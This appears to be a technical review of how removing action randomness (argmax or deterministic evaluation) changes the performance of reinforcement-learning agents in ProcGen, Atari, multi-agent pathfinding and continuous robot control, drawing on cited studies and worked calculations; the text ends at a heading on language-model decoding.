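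This proof relies on a rare, very large penalty, but the guessing task leads to the same conclusion because a deterministic agent can get stuck on a wrong guess. With a limit of 1,000 guesses, a deterministic policy that is right on 99% of pictures makes 10 wrong guesses on average, while random guessing makes 9. With the actual limit of 20, the deterministic policy does worse than random only if its accuracy is below about 60%.

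Ghosh and colleagues show that adding randomness everywhere can fail, even when some randomness helps. In one example, an agent moves down a tree of left-or-right choices, n choices deep, with the goal at either the far left or the far right. Any other end point sends the agent back to the top. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the top and then keeps to that side, so each attempt succeeds half the time. A deterministic policy can reach only one of the two possible goals.

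A policy that is random at every choice will often take a wrong turn on the way down the tree. If it does so 5% of the time, as epsilon-greedy choice does with ε = 0.1 and two actions, an attempt with n choices succeeds with probability at most ½ × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, which is 19% for 20 choices and 0.3% for 100. As the tree gets deeper, the policy's advantage over uniformly random play becomes an arbitrarily small fraction of the best policy's advantage. The same is true of a policy whose entropy is kept above some fixed level in every state by an entropy bonus.

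The agent should be random only where it is uncertain, and neither epsilon-greedy choice nor an entropy bonus measures that uncertainty. The bonus does produce the right mixture of actions in special cases, such as Ghosh and colleagues' guessing problem with a particular set of prior beliefs.

### Exploring deliberately in new levels

Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP, an algorithm that acts more randomly where the policies it trains disagree. It trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. It is nearly deterministic where the four agree on one action.

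The LEEP experiments used four games from ProcGen, a collection of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. After training on 200 levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, replaced the random actions with purposeful exploration. Their algorithm, ExpGen, trains ten PPO policies to maximize reward and one policy with memory to visit as many different states as possible. In a new level, if enough of the ten policies choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it follows the exploration policy for a few steps.

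The number of those steps is random. If it were fixed, the exploring policy might move the agent to a state where the other policies agree on moving straight back, and the agent would go back and forth between the two states.

The results on Maze, where reaching the goal scores 10, separate the effect of random actions from that of purposeful exploration:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
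|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, one random action on disagreement | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

All these agents trained on 200 levels, and the figures are averages over ten runs. Taking random actions on disagreement adds 0.6 points to PPO's score, and ExpGen adds 2.6. In the main comparison, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels. PPO scored 2.4 on Heist, below the 3.5 that counts as trivial performance.

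The benefit doesn't extend to every game. ExpGen scored lower than PPO on Plunder and Leaper, and LEEP scored lower than PPO in 13 of the 16 games. LEEP scored low partly because it learned slowly, since it also did badly on the training levels of several games. For each game, Zisselman and colleagues also chose how many policies had to agree. In five games they chose one, which is always satisfied, so the exploring policy should never have taken over. They also warn that an agent should limit its exploration where a wrong action can be disastrous.

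### Memory as a remedy

An agent that can use everything it has observed and done does not need randomness, because that history can serve as the state and the theorem about deterministic policies applies again. In the corridor, the agent with memory needs three steps on average instead of four, always reaches the goal, and passes a deterministic test. In the tree, it can try the far left and, if that fails, the far right, so it needs at most two attempts. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* cites a proof that even deterministic policies with a limited history can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

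Memoryless policies, however, need far fewer parameters and much less computation than policies with memory, as *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out. An agent with memory also has to learn to use it well. In the Maze results, memory didn't improve PPO's score on new levels, which Zisselman and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They also trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. It solved 85% of those mazes, apparently by working out which one it was in and replaying a memorised route, but did no better than a random policy on new ones. Memory did help the policy they trained to explore.

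Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, found another limit in a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The agent sees and controls one variable, which is also affected by a second, hidden variable. The best memoryless policy is deterministic and performs 10.4% worse than the ideal controller, so this agent hardly needs memory and doesn't need randomness. But a standard learning algorithm settles on a policy that performs 35% worse than the best memoryless one, because the hidden variable distorts its value estimates. In Gözel's experiments, looking further ahead before relying on those estimates helped, but giving the agent memory didn't. Gözel doesn't claim that memory is useless in general.

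### What argmax takes away

Suppose PPO learns to go west 52% of the time and east 48% in the corridor's identical cells. This is almost the best memoryless policy, and with sampling it succeeds from every start. Argmax removes the useful eastward moves, so the agent always goes west in those cells and fails from half of the starts. If every test episode started in the fourth cell, the same agent would score 100% under argmax and seem to need no noise.

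The PPO agent in the maze corner also does well with sampling and fails under argmax, but a better deterministic policy exists there (always go north), and further training could find it. In the corridor, further training of the same memoryless agent can't produce a deterministic policy that works from both sides.

The two explanations are harder to separate in new levels. If an agent gets stuck at a wall in one, its network may have misjudged the level, and sampling lets it try something else. Its action probabilities may also be a poor guide to what to try, because ordinary PPO doesn't train them to reflect uncertainty about unfamiliar levels. So an agent that fails under argmax in a new level may have learned a great deal about the game but have no way to recover from a mistake except by chance.

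## How much do game scores change when the agent's randomness is removed?

Removing the randomness can change scores substantially, in either direction. Two recent studies tested trained PPO agents on sixteen games, once sampling their actions and once always taking the most probable action (argmax). Switching to argmax cut the score by 90% in one game and raised it by more than 60% in three others. Older Atari experiments suggested effects in both directions but did not measure them cleanly.

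### Early evidence from Atari

Defazio and Graepel suspected that epsilon-greedy exploration mainly helps by breaking up loops and useless repetition. They trained simple linear learners on 55 Atari games for 5,000 episodes, then ran 500 test episodes in which Q-learning acted greedily, without random actions. Its scores rose a lot in Seaquest, Assault, Time Pilot and Asterix and a little in many other games, but fell sharply in Tutankham and Space Invaders. Crazy Climber was also difficult, because the player mostly climbs straight up but occasionally has to step sideways around an obstacle. They give no figures for these changes, and the training scores used for comparison came from policies that were still learning.

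The same difference in noise affects the ranking of algorithms. SARSA scored higher than Q-learning in 44 of 54 games, but SARSA kept its random actions during the test and Q-learning did not. The noise is probably not the main reason for SARSA's lead, because R-learning, another off-policy method tested without random actions, did almost as well as SARSA.

*The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) compared two groups of agents produced by HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. One group evolved in fully deterministic games and could memorise sequences of moves. The other evolved with noise (ε = 0.005) and scored lower than the first group in the deterministic games.

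This doesn't show that the agents evolved with noise depended on it. An agent depends on noise if it does worse without noise than with it, but this result compares two different agents, both without noise. Those evolved with noise may have scored lower only because the noise had kept them from memorising. Hausknecht and Stone assume that forcing random actions on a learning agent always lowers its score, but the later PPO results contradict this.

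Their experiment provides better evidence of the opposite weakness, where agents fail when randomness is added. Across 61 games, random actions at a rate of 0.005 were enough to disrupt the memorising agents. Randomly repeating the previous action disrupted them just as much but had very little effect on the other group.

### ProcGen agents with and without sampling

Keshari tested the same frozen agents on the same levels with both sampling and argmax, a comparison missing from the older work. The agents were trained with PPO for 8 million steps on 200 levels of each of eight ProcGen games. Each game had six agents, covering two designs for the image-processing network with three random seeds each, which gave 48 checkpoints in total. Each checkpoint played 384 episodes on new levels with sampling and 384 with argmax. A uniformly random policy played the same selection of levels, and its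 score is the random floor.

In miner, a game about digging for diamonds, the agents averaged 5.93 when their actions were sampled, about five times the 1.17 that random play scored. When the same networks always took their most probable action (argmax), they averaged 0.60, about half as much as random play, and all six agents scored below 1.17.

Heist is a maze with locked doors that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a gem and nothing otherwise. On new levels, the sampled policies scored 2.88 (about 29% of levels completed), random play 3.15 (about 32%) and argmax 0.45 (about 5%). The drop was smaller in Coinrun, a platform game, from 5.72 with sampling to 3.57 with argmax, compared with 3.28 for random play. Argmax scored 4.81 in Coinrun with one network design and 2.34, below random play, with the other.

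Argmax scored higher than sampling in two games, fruitbot and bossfight. In fruitbot it scored 25.79 to sampling's 22.89 and was ahead for all six agents. In bossfight it averaged 2.28 to sampling's 1.36 and was ahead for five of the six. In starpilot, bigfish and dodgeball, the difference was within measurement noise. So no fixed correction can convert argmax scores to sampling scores, or the reverse.

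### The failure also occurs on training levels

In miner, argmax does badly even on the levels the agent trained on, scoring 1.21 compared with 7.48 for sampling and 1.24 for random play. Misjudging what it sees in new levels therefore can't fully explain why the agent needs randomness. Unfamiliar levels may still widen the gap, since argmax keeps 16% of the sampled score on training levels and only 10% on new ones.

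The sampled policies did no better than random play on new heist levels, so those results are hard to interpret by themselves. Keshari also trained heist agents for 25 million steps, using more parallel copies of the game. With sampling, these agents completed 69% of their training levels and scored 6.94, so they had clearly learned something. With argmax, they scored 3.55 on the same levels, about the same as random play at 3.54.

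Argmax can also make such agents appear to generalise better. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the score on training levels minus the score on new ones. In the game miner, the gap is 1.55 with sampling and 0.61 with argmax. The argmax gap is smaller only because the agents score so low on both sets.

### Did argmax fail because of duplicate actions?

ProcGen gives every game the same 15 actions, but many have identical effects, and miner has only five distinct moves. Argmax can pick a less likely move when the most likely move's probability is split among duplicate actions, as with the two exits from the maze corner. It could therefore fail in miner without the agent getting stuck in a loop.

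Keshari tested this explanation with a deterministic rule called merged argmax. Keshari first identified equivalent actions by copying 400 states from each game, trying every action in each copy and comparing what followed. Merged argmax adds up the probabilities within each group of equivalent actions, picks the group with the highest total and takes the most probable action in it.

Merged argmax picked a different group from ordinary argmax on 38% of steps in miner, 61% in coinrun and 73% in heist, but it did not score significantly better in any of the eight games. It scored 0.47 in miner, 2.71 in coinrun and 0.08 in heist.

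Duplicate actions are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The remaining explanation is that an agent using argmax follows a narrow, arbitrary preference and repeats a failing path that random play would eventually leave. Keshari calls this plausible but says the experiments do not isolate it. Counting how often the agents returned to the same state would have given more direct evidence of traps.

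The check also has limits, because the groups come from states that random play reached, and actions that are equivalent only in some states remain separate. In starpilot, merging lowered the average score from 17.89 to 14.70. The drop was not statistically significant, but merging should have made little difference there, so some groups may contain actions that differ in the states a trained agent visits.

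The agents were weak. They averaged 0.19 on new levels, on a standard ProcGen scale where 0 is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen and 1 is the maximum. The study covers one algorithm and half of the ProcGen games, in easy mode, with six agents for most comparisons. Better agents often have more sharply peaked action probabilities, so the effect may shrink with training, though the longer heist runs show that it doesn't always disappear.

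### What published ProcGen scores measure

Keshari also examined the evaluation code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test on new levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or related methods.

Nine of the eleven projects don't explicitly choose between sampling and greedy actions when they run the evaluation. Three of these leave a function at its default setting, which is sampling. The other six take their test scores from episodes that run alongside training and use the same code to choose actions. The remaining two projects set the rule deliberately. One passes "deterministic = False" to the evaluation, and the other has a documented option, which it sets to sampling for PPO and to greedy actions for DQN.

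Sampling is a reasonable choice for PPO, and Keshari doesn't claim that any published score is wrong. But these scores don't measure how the agents would do without randomness. A miner agent with an excellent published score could fail completely when someone downloads it and runs it with Stable-Baselines3's standard evaluation function, which uses argmax by default.

### Atari agents under eleven action rules

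Jang and colleagues tested a wider range of randomness. They trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games, for 10 million steps, and ran each agent for 100 episodes under each of eleven action rules. One rule was argmax. Five others sampled at different temperatures, where the temperature T controls how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

π_T(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1/T)

At T = 1, this is the policy as trained. It approaches argmax as T falls towards 0, and uniformly random play as T grows. The other five rules removed the least likely actions, turned the network's outputs into a much flatter probability distribution, or did both.

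Sampling at a low temperature keeps some randomness, unlike argmax. The PPO agent in the maze corner pushes east with probability 40% and goes north with probability 35%. At T = 0.1, these probabilities become 79% and 21%, so the agent still leaves the corner after about five steps on average. An action that had a probability of 1% practically disappears. Low temperatures therefore keep the randomness where the best actions are nearly tied and remove rare mistakes, whereas epsilon-greedy picks its random actions without regard to their probabilities.

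The table combines both studies. The ProcGen scores are for new levels. The last column shows scores for uniformly random play in ProcGen and for T = 10, which is nearly uniform, in Atari.

| Game | Argmax | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | Sampled as trained (T = 1) | Random or nearly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ProcGen (Keshari)** | | | | | |
| Miner | 0.60 | – | – | 5.93 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 0.45 | – | – | 2.88 | 3.15 |
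| Coinrun | 3.57 | – | – | 5.72 | 3.28 |
| Dodgeball | 0.82 | – | – | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| Starpilot | 17.89 | – | – | 18.35 | 1.67 |
| Bigfish | 3.19 | – | – | 2.82 | 0.84 |
| Fruitbot | 25.79 | – | – | 22.89 | −2.66 |
| Bossfight | 2.28 | – | – | 1.36 | 0.09 |
| **Atari (Jang and colleagues)** | | | | | |
| Breakout | 153.8 | 198.0 | 242.0 | 205.2 | 4.7 |
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 | 283 |
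| Freeway | 21.41 | 21.37 | 21.36 | 22.00 | 3.82 |
| Pong | 21.00 | 20.99 | 20.95 | 20.84 | −19.08 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 3.7 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 | 0.5 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 | 312 |
| KungFuMaster | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 | 966 |

None of the Atari agents' scores fell close to random play under argmax. Argmax scored higher than the policy as trained in five of the eight games, most clearly in Qbert and KungFuMaster. Sampling helped most in Breakout, where the score was 57% higher at T = 0.5 than under argmax.

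### Which of the Atari differences are real?

Jang and colleagues count five games in which at least one less deterministic rule beat argmax. This count exaggerates the benefit of randomness, because they compare argmax with the best of ten alternatives. In Enduro, the best alternative scored only 1.6% higher than argmax, which is about one standard error if the episodes are independent.

Freeway's small gain is hard to attribute to randomness. The game has three actions, so a rule that removes the two least likely ones should always choose the same action as argmax. Yet this rule scored 22.03, about the same as sampling and more than argmax's 21.41. The code may not have matched its description exactly.

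In Breakout, one of the flatter rules also happens to be equivalent to argmax, because it removes two of the four actions and gives all the probability to the better of the remaining two. It scored 146.5, and argmax scored 153.8. Repeating the measurement therefore changed the score by about 7 points, while sampling at T = 0.5 added 88, which supports the result.

In Breakout, the best episode scored 417 points with argmax and 429 with sampling at T = 0.5, while the worst scored 6 and 22, respectively. The scores formed a low group and a high group, and sampling at T = 1 put fewer episodes in the low group. Sampling therefore helped by preventing bad episodes, not by improving the best ones. This would fit agents that freeze after losing a ball, but it would also fit agents that lose their balls early without freezing.

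Jang and colleagues suggest that mild randomness may free agents from repetitive loops or help when different situations look alike, which could explain the measured benefit in Breakout. They did not test this hypothesis or report how many episodes ended in a loop.

They are more confident about why randomness hurts in other games. After each unlikely action they measured the temporal-difference error, which compares the value network's estimate before a step with the reward and estimate after it:

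δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error was often negative after unlikely actions, averaging −10.67 for the least likely ones in KungFuMaster at T = 2. They conclude that the value network is too optimistic in these cases and that this causes the lower scores.

The conclusion doesn't follow. V(s) is an average over the actions the policy normally takes. Even if V were accurate, the average error after action a would be Q(s, a) − V(s), which is negative for any action worse than that average. So the negative errors mostly show that the unlikely actions were bad. PPO also doesn't use its value network to choose actions during a test, so errors in that network can't directly lower the test score.

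### What predicts whether sampling helps?

The two rules can differ only if the policy spreads its probability over several actions. The Boxing agents had an entropy of 20% of the maximum at T = 1, and removing the randomness hardly changed their score. In heist, where the change was large, the entropy was 95% of the maximum. But entropy does not predict which rule is better:

| Game | Entropy as a share of the maximum | Better rule |
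|---|---|---|
| Miner | 77% | Sampling |
| Fruitbot | 77% | Argmax |
| Breakout | 52% | Sampling |
| Qbert | 49% | Argmax |

Duplicate actions don't explain the contrast between miner and fruitbot. After Keshari merged the actions that were equivalent in each state, the policies' entropies in the two games were still almost equal. Bossfight also doesn't fit the idea that flat policies need sampling. Its policy's entropy was 86% of the maximum, yet argmax seemed to do better than sampling.

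Total entropy also doesn't show which actions get the probability. In Pong, sampling at T = 1 had an entropy of 1.13 and scored 20.84 out of 21. One of the flatter rules, applied after removing two actions, had a lower entropy of 0.90 but scored only 2.80. This is probably because several of Pong's six actions do the same thing during a rally, so a policy can choose among them at random without affecting play.

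Whether removing randomness raises or lowers the score depends on how much harm a mistake does. Machado and colleagues point out that in Qbert a single wrong action can make the player jump off the pyramid and lose a life. The more random the Qbert agents were, the less they scored. In a maze, by contrast, a wrong step usually wastes only a little time, while repeating the same useless action can waste the entire episode.

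A simple calculation shows how the two risks compare. Suppose argmax makes no fatal mistakes but gets stuck in a fraction t of episodes. Sampling always escapes in time, but on each of n dangerous steps it has a probability d of choosing a fatal action. Sampling succeeds more often if

(1 − d)ⁿ > 1 − t

If the sampled policy has a d = 0.5% chance of dying at each dangerous step, it survives 61% of episodes with 100 such steps, so argmax is better unless it gets stuck in more than 39% of episodes. With ten dangerous steps, the sampled policy survives 95% of episodes and is better if argmax gets stuck in more than 5%.

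The size of the change probably also depends on whether the player's situation changes when the player does nothing useful. In miner, heist and coinrun, a player can push against an obstacle indefinitely. In fruitbot, the screen keeps scrolling, so the player soon faces a different situation even after a poor action. This explanation fits the results for these four games, but it was proposed after the fact, and neither study tested it.

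A little randomness can work better than either none or a lot. In KungFuMaster, agents scored 37% more at T = 0.1 than under argmax, but 40% less at T = 1. The success rate in the maze with a ledge before the corner also peaked at an intermediate ε. At T = 0.1, the KungFuMaster agents may have benefited from random choices between nearly equal actions without making many of the serious mistakes. Confirming this would require a record of the states they visited.

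### Several agents that block one another

Removing randomness can make agents get stuck in a different way when several share a space. In multi-agent path finding, each agent on a grid has its own goal, and no two agents may occupy the same cell or swap places. Agents can block one another and stop moving (deadlock) or keep moving without making progress (livelock).

Suppose two agents meet head-on in a corridor two cells wide. Both try to avoid the other by switching lanes. If they always switch at the same time, they remain face to face forever. Now let each agent independently choose the north lane with probability p and the south lane otherwise. They choose different lanes, and can pass, with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this takes two attempts on average, and at p = 0.95 it takes 10.5. Under argmax, both always choose north and never pass. (A rule such as "keep to your own right"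 would solve the problem without randomness, but the agents would have to learn it.)

Learned path-finding policies can also fail in this way. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (2024) converted each agent's action probabilities into an order of preference, which a separate procedure used to prevent collisions. Sampling the order from these probabilities worked substantially better than always ranking the actions from most to least probable. With the fixed ranking, agents in the failed runs moved back and forth between the same positions. Sampling made this less common because agents sometimes tried a different action in the same situation.

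Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, also found that deterministic choices led to deadlocks and livelocks. Sampling was more robust but produced longer routes. In *Pairwise is Not Enough*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2026) trained an extra module to choose each agent's temperature, between 0.5 and 1. This made the policies more decisive and improved the quality of the solutions, but fewer runs got every agent to its goal.

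Both papers trained their path-finding policies to imitate a planning program's solutions, so the agents did not learn to rely on random exploration. Their failures show only what can happen when a fixed choice replaces sampling from learned probabilities. There is less evidence for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *SCRIMP* (2023) combines reinforcement learning with imitation. When agents are about to collide, its software calculates a priority for each and picks at random which one may move, favouring those with higher priority. Always choosing the highest-priority agent gave slightly worse results.

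According to *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), current systems build the order of preference either by sampling or deterministically.

The 2025 path-finding system keeps the deterministic choices and handles the traps separately. It checks the last few steps for any agent that has not reached its goal and is in the same cell as before, with the same neighbours. It then returns to the earlier position and replaces the network's preferences for that agent with a simple rule that favours moving towards the goal. In the most crowded test maps, this detection contributed substantially to shorter routes. It resembles the rule against revisiting states in planning problems, but it acts only after an agent has repeated a state, so agents can use the network's choices everywhere else.

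## When can the noise be switched off safely in continuous control?

Switching off the noise is usually safe when a slightly different action has a slightly different effect, as in many robot tasks. A robot's action is a set of numbers, such as joint torques, and in training it is

a = μ(s) + noise

where μ(s) is the mean action in state s and the noise is typically Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If σ is small, most actions in training were close to the mean action, so a deterministic test, which uses only the mean, runs nearly the same policy. In a maze no action lies between east and north, and argmax can remove an action that the agent took 35% of the time.

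### A bound on the change in return

Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, analysed the common practice of training with noise and deploying without it. If the action consists of d numbers, then for every policy

|J_off − J_on| ≤ Lσ√d

where J_on and J_off are the expected returns with and without noise. The constant L limits how fast the return can change with the actions. If the action at step t shifts by a small distance, the return changes by at most L_t times that distance, and L is the sum of L_t over all steps.

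The best policy for the noisy task, run without noise, therefore falls short of the best deterministic policy by at most 2Lσ√d. The factor of 2 appears because the Lσ√d bound applies once to each policy. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues also construct a task where the shortfall is 0.28Lσ√d, so nobody can improve the 2Lσ√d bound by more than a constant factor.

Two conditions on the environment are enough to guarantee a finite L. The reward may change by at most L_r per unit of action, and the logarithm of the probability density of each next state by at most L_p. With rewards between −R_max and R_max,

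L ≤ L_r/(1 − γ) + L_p R_max/(1 − γ)²

This can be very large. If L_r, L_p and R_max are all 1 and γ is 0.99, the right-hand side is 10,100. For six joints and σ = 0.1, the bound allows the return to change by about 2,470, although the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200. The theorem is more useful for showing how the loss scales with noise and dimension than for predicting its size.

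The condition on next states also excludes deterministic simulators, where a small change in action can lead to a state that had probability zero under the original action. The bound may still hold there, because it only requires the return to change gradually.

### A smooth task

The proof uses a task with a single decision. The reward is 1 at a = 0, falls by 1 per unit to the left and by ½ per unit to the right, and never drops below 0, so L = 1. With uniform noise centered on the mean, the best mean is σ/√3, slightly to the right of 0, because the reward falls twice as fast on the left.

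| σ | Best mean with noise | Reward with noise | Same mean without noise | Shortfall from 1 | Largest shortfall the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.942 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.115 | 0.885 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.711 | 0.856 | 0.144 | 1.0 |

Removing the noise raises the reward in every row. The policy still isn't the best deterministic one, because it keeps a safety margin that is unnecessary without noise.

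### A kerb and a cliff

Suppose a wheeled robot has to push with a force above 1 to climb a kerb, and any weaker push leaves it where it is. Its mean force is 0.7. With Gaussian noise and σ = 0.2, a push exceeds 1 with probability 6.7%, so the robot needs 15 pushes on average and almost certainly climbs within 200. Without noise, it never climbs. No finite Lipschitz constant L exists for this task, because without noise a mean force just below 1 fails and one just above 1 succeeds.

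The wait is also much more sensitive to the amount of noise than in the maze. Halving ε doubles the wait at the wall, but halving σ to 0.1 raises the average wait at the kerb from 15 pushes to about 740. At that noise level, the robot climbs the kerb within 200 pushes only 24% of the time.

Even perfect training can produce a policy that depends on noise if effort is penalized. Suppose the penalty for each push is the square of its force, and the robot tries until it succeeds. If p is the chance that a push succeeds, the expected total penalty is (μ² + σ²)/p. With σ = 0.2, a mean force of about 1.18 minimizes this total, and the robot climbs without noise too. With σ = 1, the best mean force is about 0.76, and the expected penalty is 3.9. That policy is optimal for its noise level but never succeeds without noise, whereas a steady push just above 1 would have a penalty of about 1.

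Varying the kerb height makes the return smooth but doesn't make it safe to switch off the noise. If the height varies between episodes so that the required force is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, a mean force of 0.7 succeeds in 20% of episodes without noise and in about 75% with σ = 0.2 and 200 pushes. L is now finite, but it adds up to 200 over the pushes, so the bound on the change in success rate is 40, even though the rate cannot exceed 1.

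Removing the noise helps near a cliff, where the return drops suddenly. Suppose a robot's reward equals its speed, but it falls and earns 0 if its speed exceeds 1. With σ = 0.1, the best mean speed is 0.83. At that mean, the average reward is 0.78 with noise and 0.83 without, because the robot no longer falls. The smoothness assumption fails at both the kerb and the cliff, but noise helps the robot succeed by carrying it over the kerb, whereas it makes the robot fail at the cliff.

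### Noise on the parameters

The training software can disturb the policy's parameters, such as its network weights, instead of disturbing every action. It draws one disturbance at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so the policy is deterministic within that episode. The bound has the same form, but d is now the number of parameters and L is how fast the return changes with them.

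Parameter noise makes a trap much easier to notice. If the robot's only parameter is its mean force, set to 0.7 with σ = 0.2 as before, it climbs the kerb at once in 6.7% of training episodes and stays stuck throughout the rest. With action noise, its training success rate is nearly 100%. Parameter noise can still make a policy look better than it is. With a mean force of 0.99, the robot succeeds in 48% of training episodes but always fails without noise.

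The drawback is the number of parameters. A two-joint robot's action is two numbers, but even a small network has more than a thousand weights.

### How much noise to train with

Smaller noise gives a better bound, but too little noise slows learning. A policy-gradient algorithm estimates how to change the policy by comparing the results of different actions or parameters. If those actions or parameters barely differ, the algorithm needs many more episodes to tell a real improvement from chance.

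Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed σ, the number of episodes needed to come within δ of the best return for the noisy task grows at most as 1/(σ²δ³) if the slopes of the rewards and transitions also change gradually, and as 1/(σ⁴δ³) otherwise. Switching off the noise adds an error of up to 3Lσ√d. To keep that error comparable to δ, σ has to shrink in proportion to δ, and the bound on episodes then grows as 1/δ⁵ or 1/δ⁷. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the bound by 32 or 128, compared with 8 if σ stays fixed.

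These guarantees assume that any policy well below the best one has a noticeable slope to follow. This assumption can fail in practice, as in the kerb example. At a mean force of 0.7 and σ = 0.05, only one push in a billion succeeds, so the robot never learns that pushing harder would help. Hidden state is another reason not to make the noise too small. In the control problem that Gözel solved exactly, weaker exploration moved the learned policy further from the best memoryless one.

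Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues present their choice of σ as proof that convergence is possible, not as a setting to use in practice. Their theory also assumes a fixed σ, so the guarantee does not apply when σ is learned along with the policy, as it often is in standard software.

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the analysis to tasks with limits on costs such as energy. Their algorithm adds each cost to the objective with a weight λ_i, which rises while the cost is over its limit. Removing the noise can change the return and every cost, so the bound on the combined objective becomes

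(1 + Σλ_i) Lσ√d

If the weights add up to 9, the possible change is ten times as large as without constraints. A policy that barely meets a limit in training may therefore break it in the test. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues add that the very small σ they recommend on theoretical grounds may be impractical because it slows learning.

### Results on simulated robots

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), who introduced soft actor-critic, made the best-known comparison. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the mean action generally earned a higher return than sampled actions. Soft actor-critic rewards entropy as well as return, so its actions are more random than they would be if it maximized return alone. The researchers note that, for the same reason, the mean isn't necessarily the best action either. They compared evaluation returns with training returns, so the difference may partly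 reflect changes in the policy during training.

The soft actor-critic paper also tested the competing algorithms DDPG and PPO without noise but left it on for soft Q-learning. Part of soft actor-critic's lead over soft Q-learning may therefore come from this difference in testing.

Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues varied the noise directly. They trained linear policies on three simulated robots, with five values of σ² from 0.01 to 100 and five runs each, and tested the final policies without noise. The gap between the returns with and without noise grew with σ, as the theory predicts. An intermediate value gave the best deterministic policy:

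| Robot | Steps per episode | Numbers in the action | Parameters | Best σ², action noise | Best σ², parameter noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 200 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 10 |
| Hopper | 100 | 3 | 33 | 10 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 6 | 102 | 10 | 1 |

Some of these values are very large. The simulator clipped each action to an allowed range. If that range was −1 to 1, as is standard for these robots, then at σ² = 10 clipping would have set about three quarters of the actions around a mean of zero to full strength. Training can therefore produce a good deterministic policy even if the robot mostly jerks back and forth while learning. On a simpler linear control problem, the best σ² was 0.001 or less, so no single value suits every task.

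Parameter noise gave the better deterministic policy on Swimmer, and action noise did on the other two. This fits the theory, in which action noise struggles with long episodes and parameter noise with many parameters. When a network with 1,344 parameters replaced Swimmer's linear policy, parameter noise produced worse deterministic policies. Action noise did about as well as before with 100 steps per episode but much worse with 200.

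In the constrained experiments, removing the noise often reduced costs. On a linear control problem with a cost on actions, policies trained with action noise consistently met the cost limit once the noise was off. This may be because the noise itself adds to the cost. If the cost is the squared action, noise with σ² = 0.001 on each of two action components adds 0.1 over 50 steps, compared with a limit of 0.9. On versions of Swimmer and Hopper with an energy cost, the gap in cost between the noisy and deterministic policies also grew with σ.

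A more recent measurement comes from a robot task called Tool-Hang. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026), Gaussian noise added to the predicted actions lowered the success rate of a single attempt. The noise was either the same size everywhere or scaled to a value that the policy had learned for each observation:

| Noise multiplier | Learned scale | Fixed scale |
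|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.125 | 79.4% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 75.9% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 67.1% | 54.9% |

With eight attempts, the noisy policies succeeded at least once in 100% of cases at every noise level tested. Noise can therefore help find a success even when it makes each attempt less reliable.

Sometimes action noise in the training data doesn't hurt performance once the noise is switched off. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) describes controllers for a smooth, low-dimensional task, trained by supervised learning on data collected with different amounts of action noise. All came close to the best possible performance in noise-free tests.

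### Why this does not carry over to mazes

Removing the noise raised the return on Ant and the success rate on Tool-Hang, and lowered the costs on the linear control problem. In tasks like these, the mean action is already roughly right, and noise mostly makes movements less accurate or wastes energy.

The theory assumes noise around a mean, but a softmax over four directions has no mean direction, and its most probable action at a maze wall may have no effect. The results for robots are therefore no reason to expect argmax to work in a game like miner. A robot can also get stuck without noise if it has to overcome a kerb, a latch or static friction in a joint.

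A policy trained in a maze can still work without noise. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues also trained a softmax policy on a grid world with walls and a limit on costs. Its return and costs stayed almost the same when they removed the randomness. Their bound doesn't cover that policy, so testing was the only way to find out that removing the randomness was safe.

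## Do language models depend on random sampling in the same way?

Language models depend on random sampling in only partly the same way. Many repeat themselves endlessly if they always choose the most probable next word, much as a PPO agent can get stuck under argmax. But models trained without reinforcement learning also repeat themselves, and in at least one case reinforcement learning greatly improved a model's score when it was tested without sampling.

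### Temperature and greedy decoding

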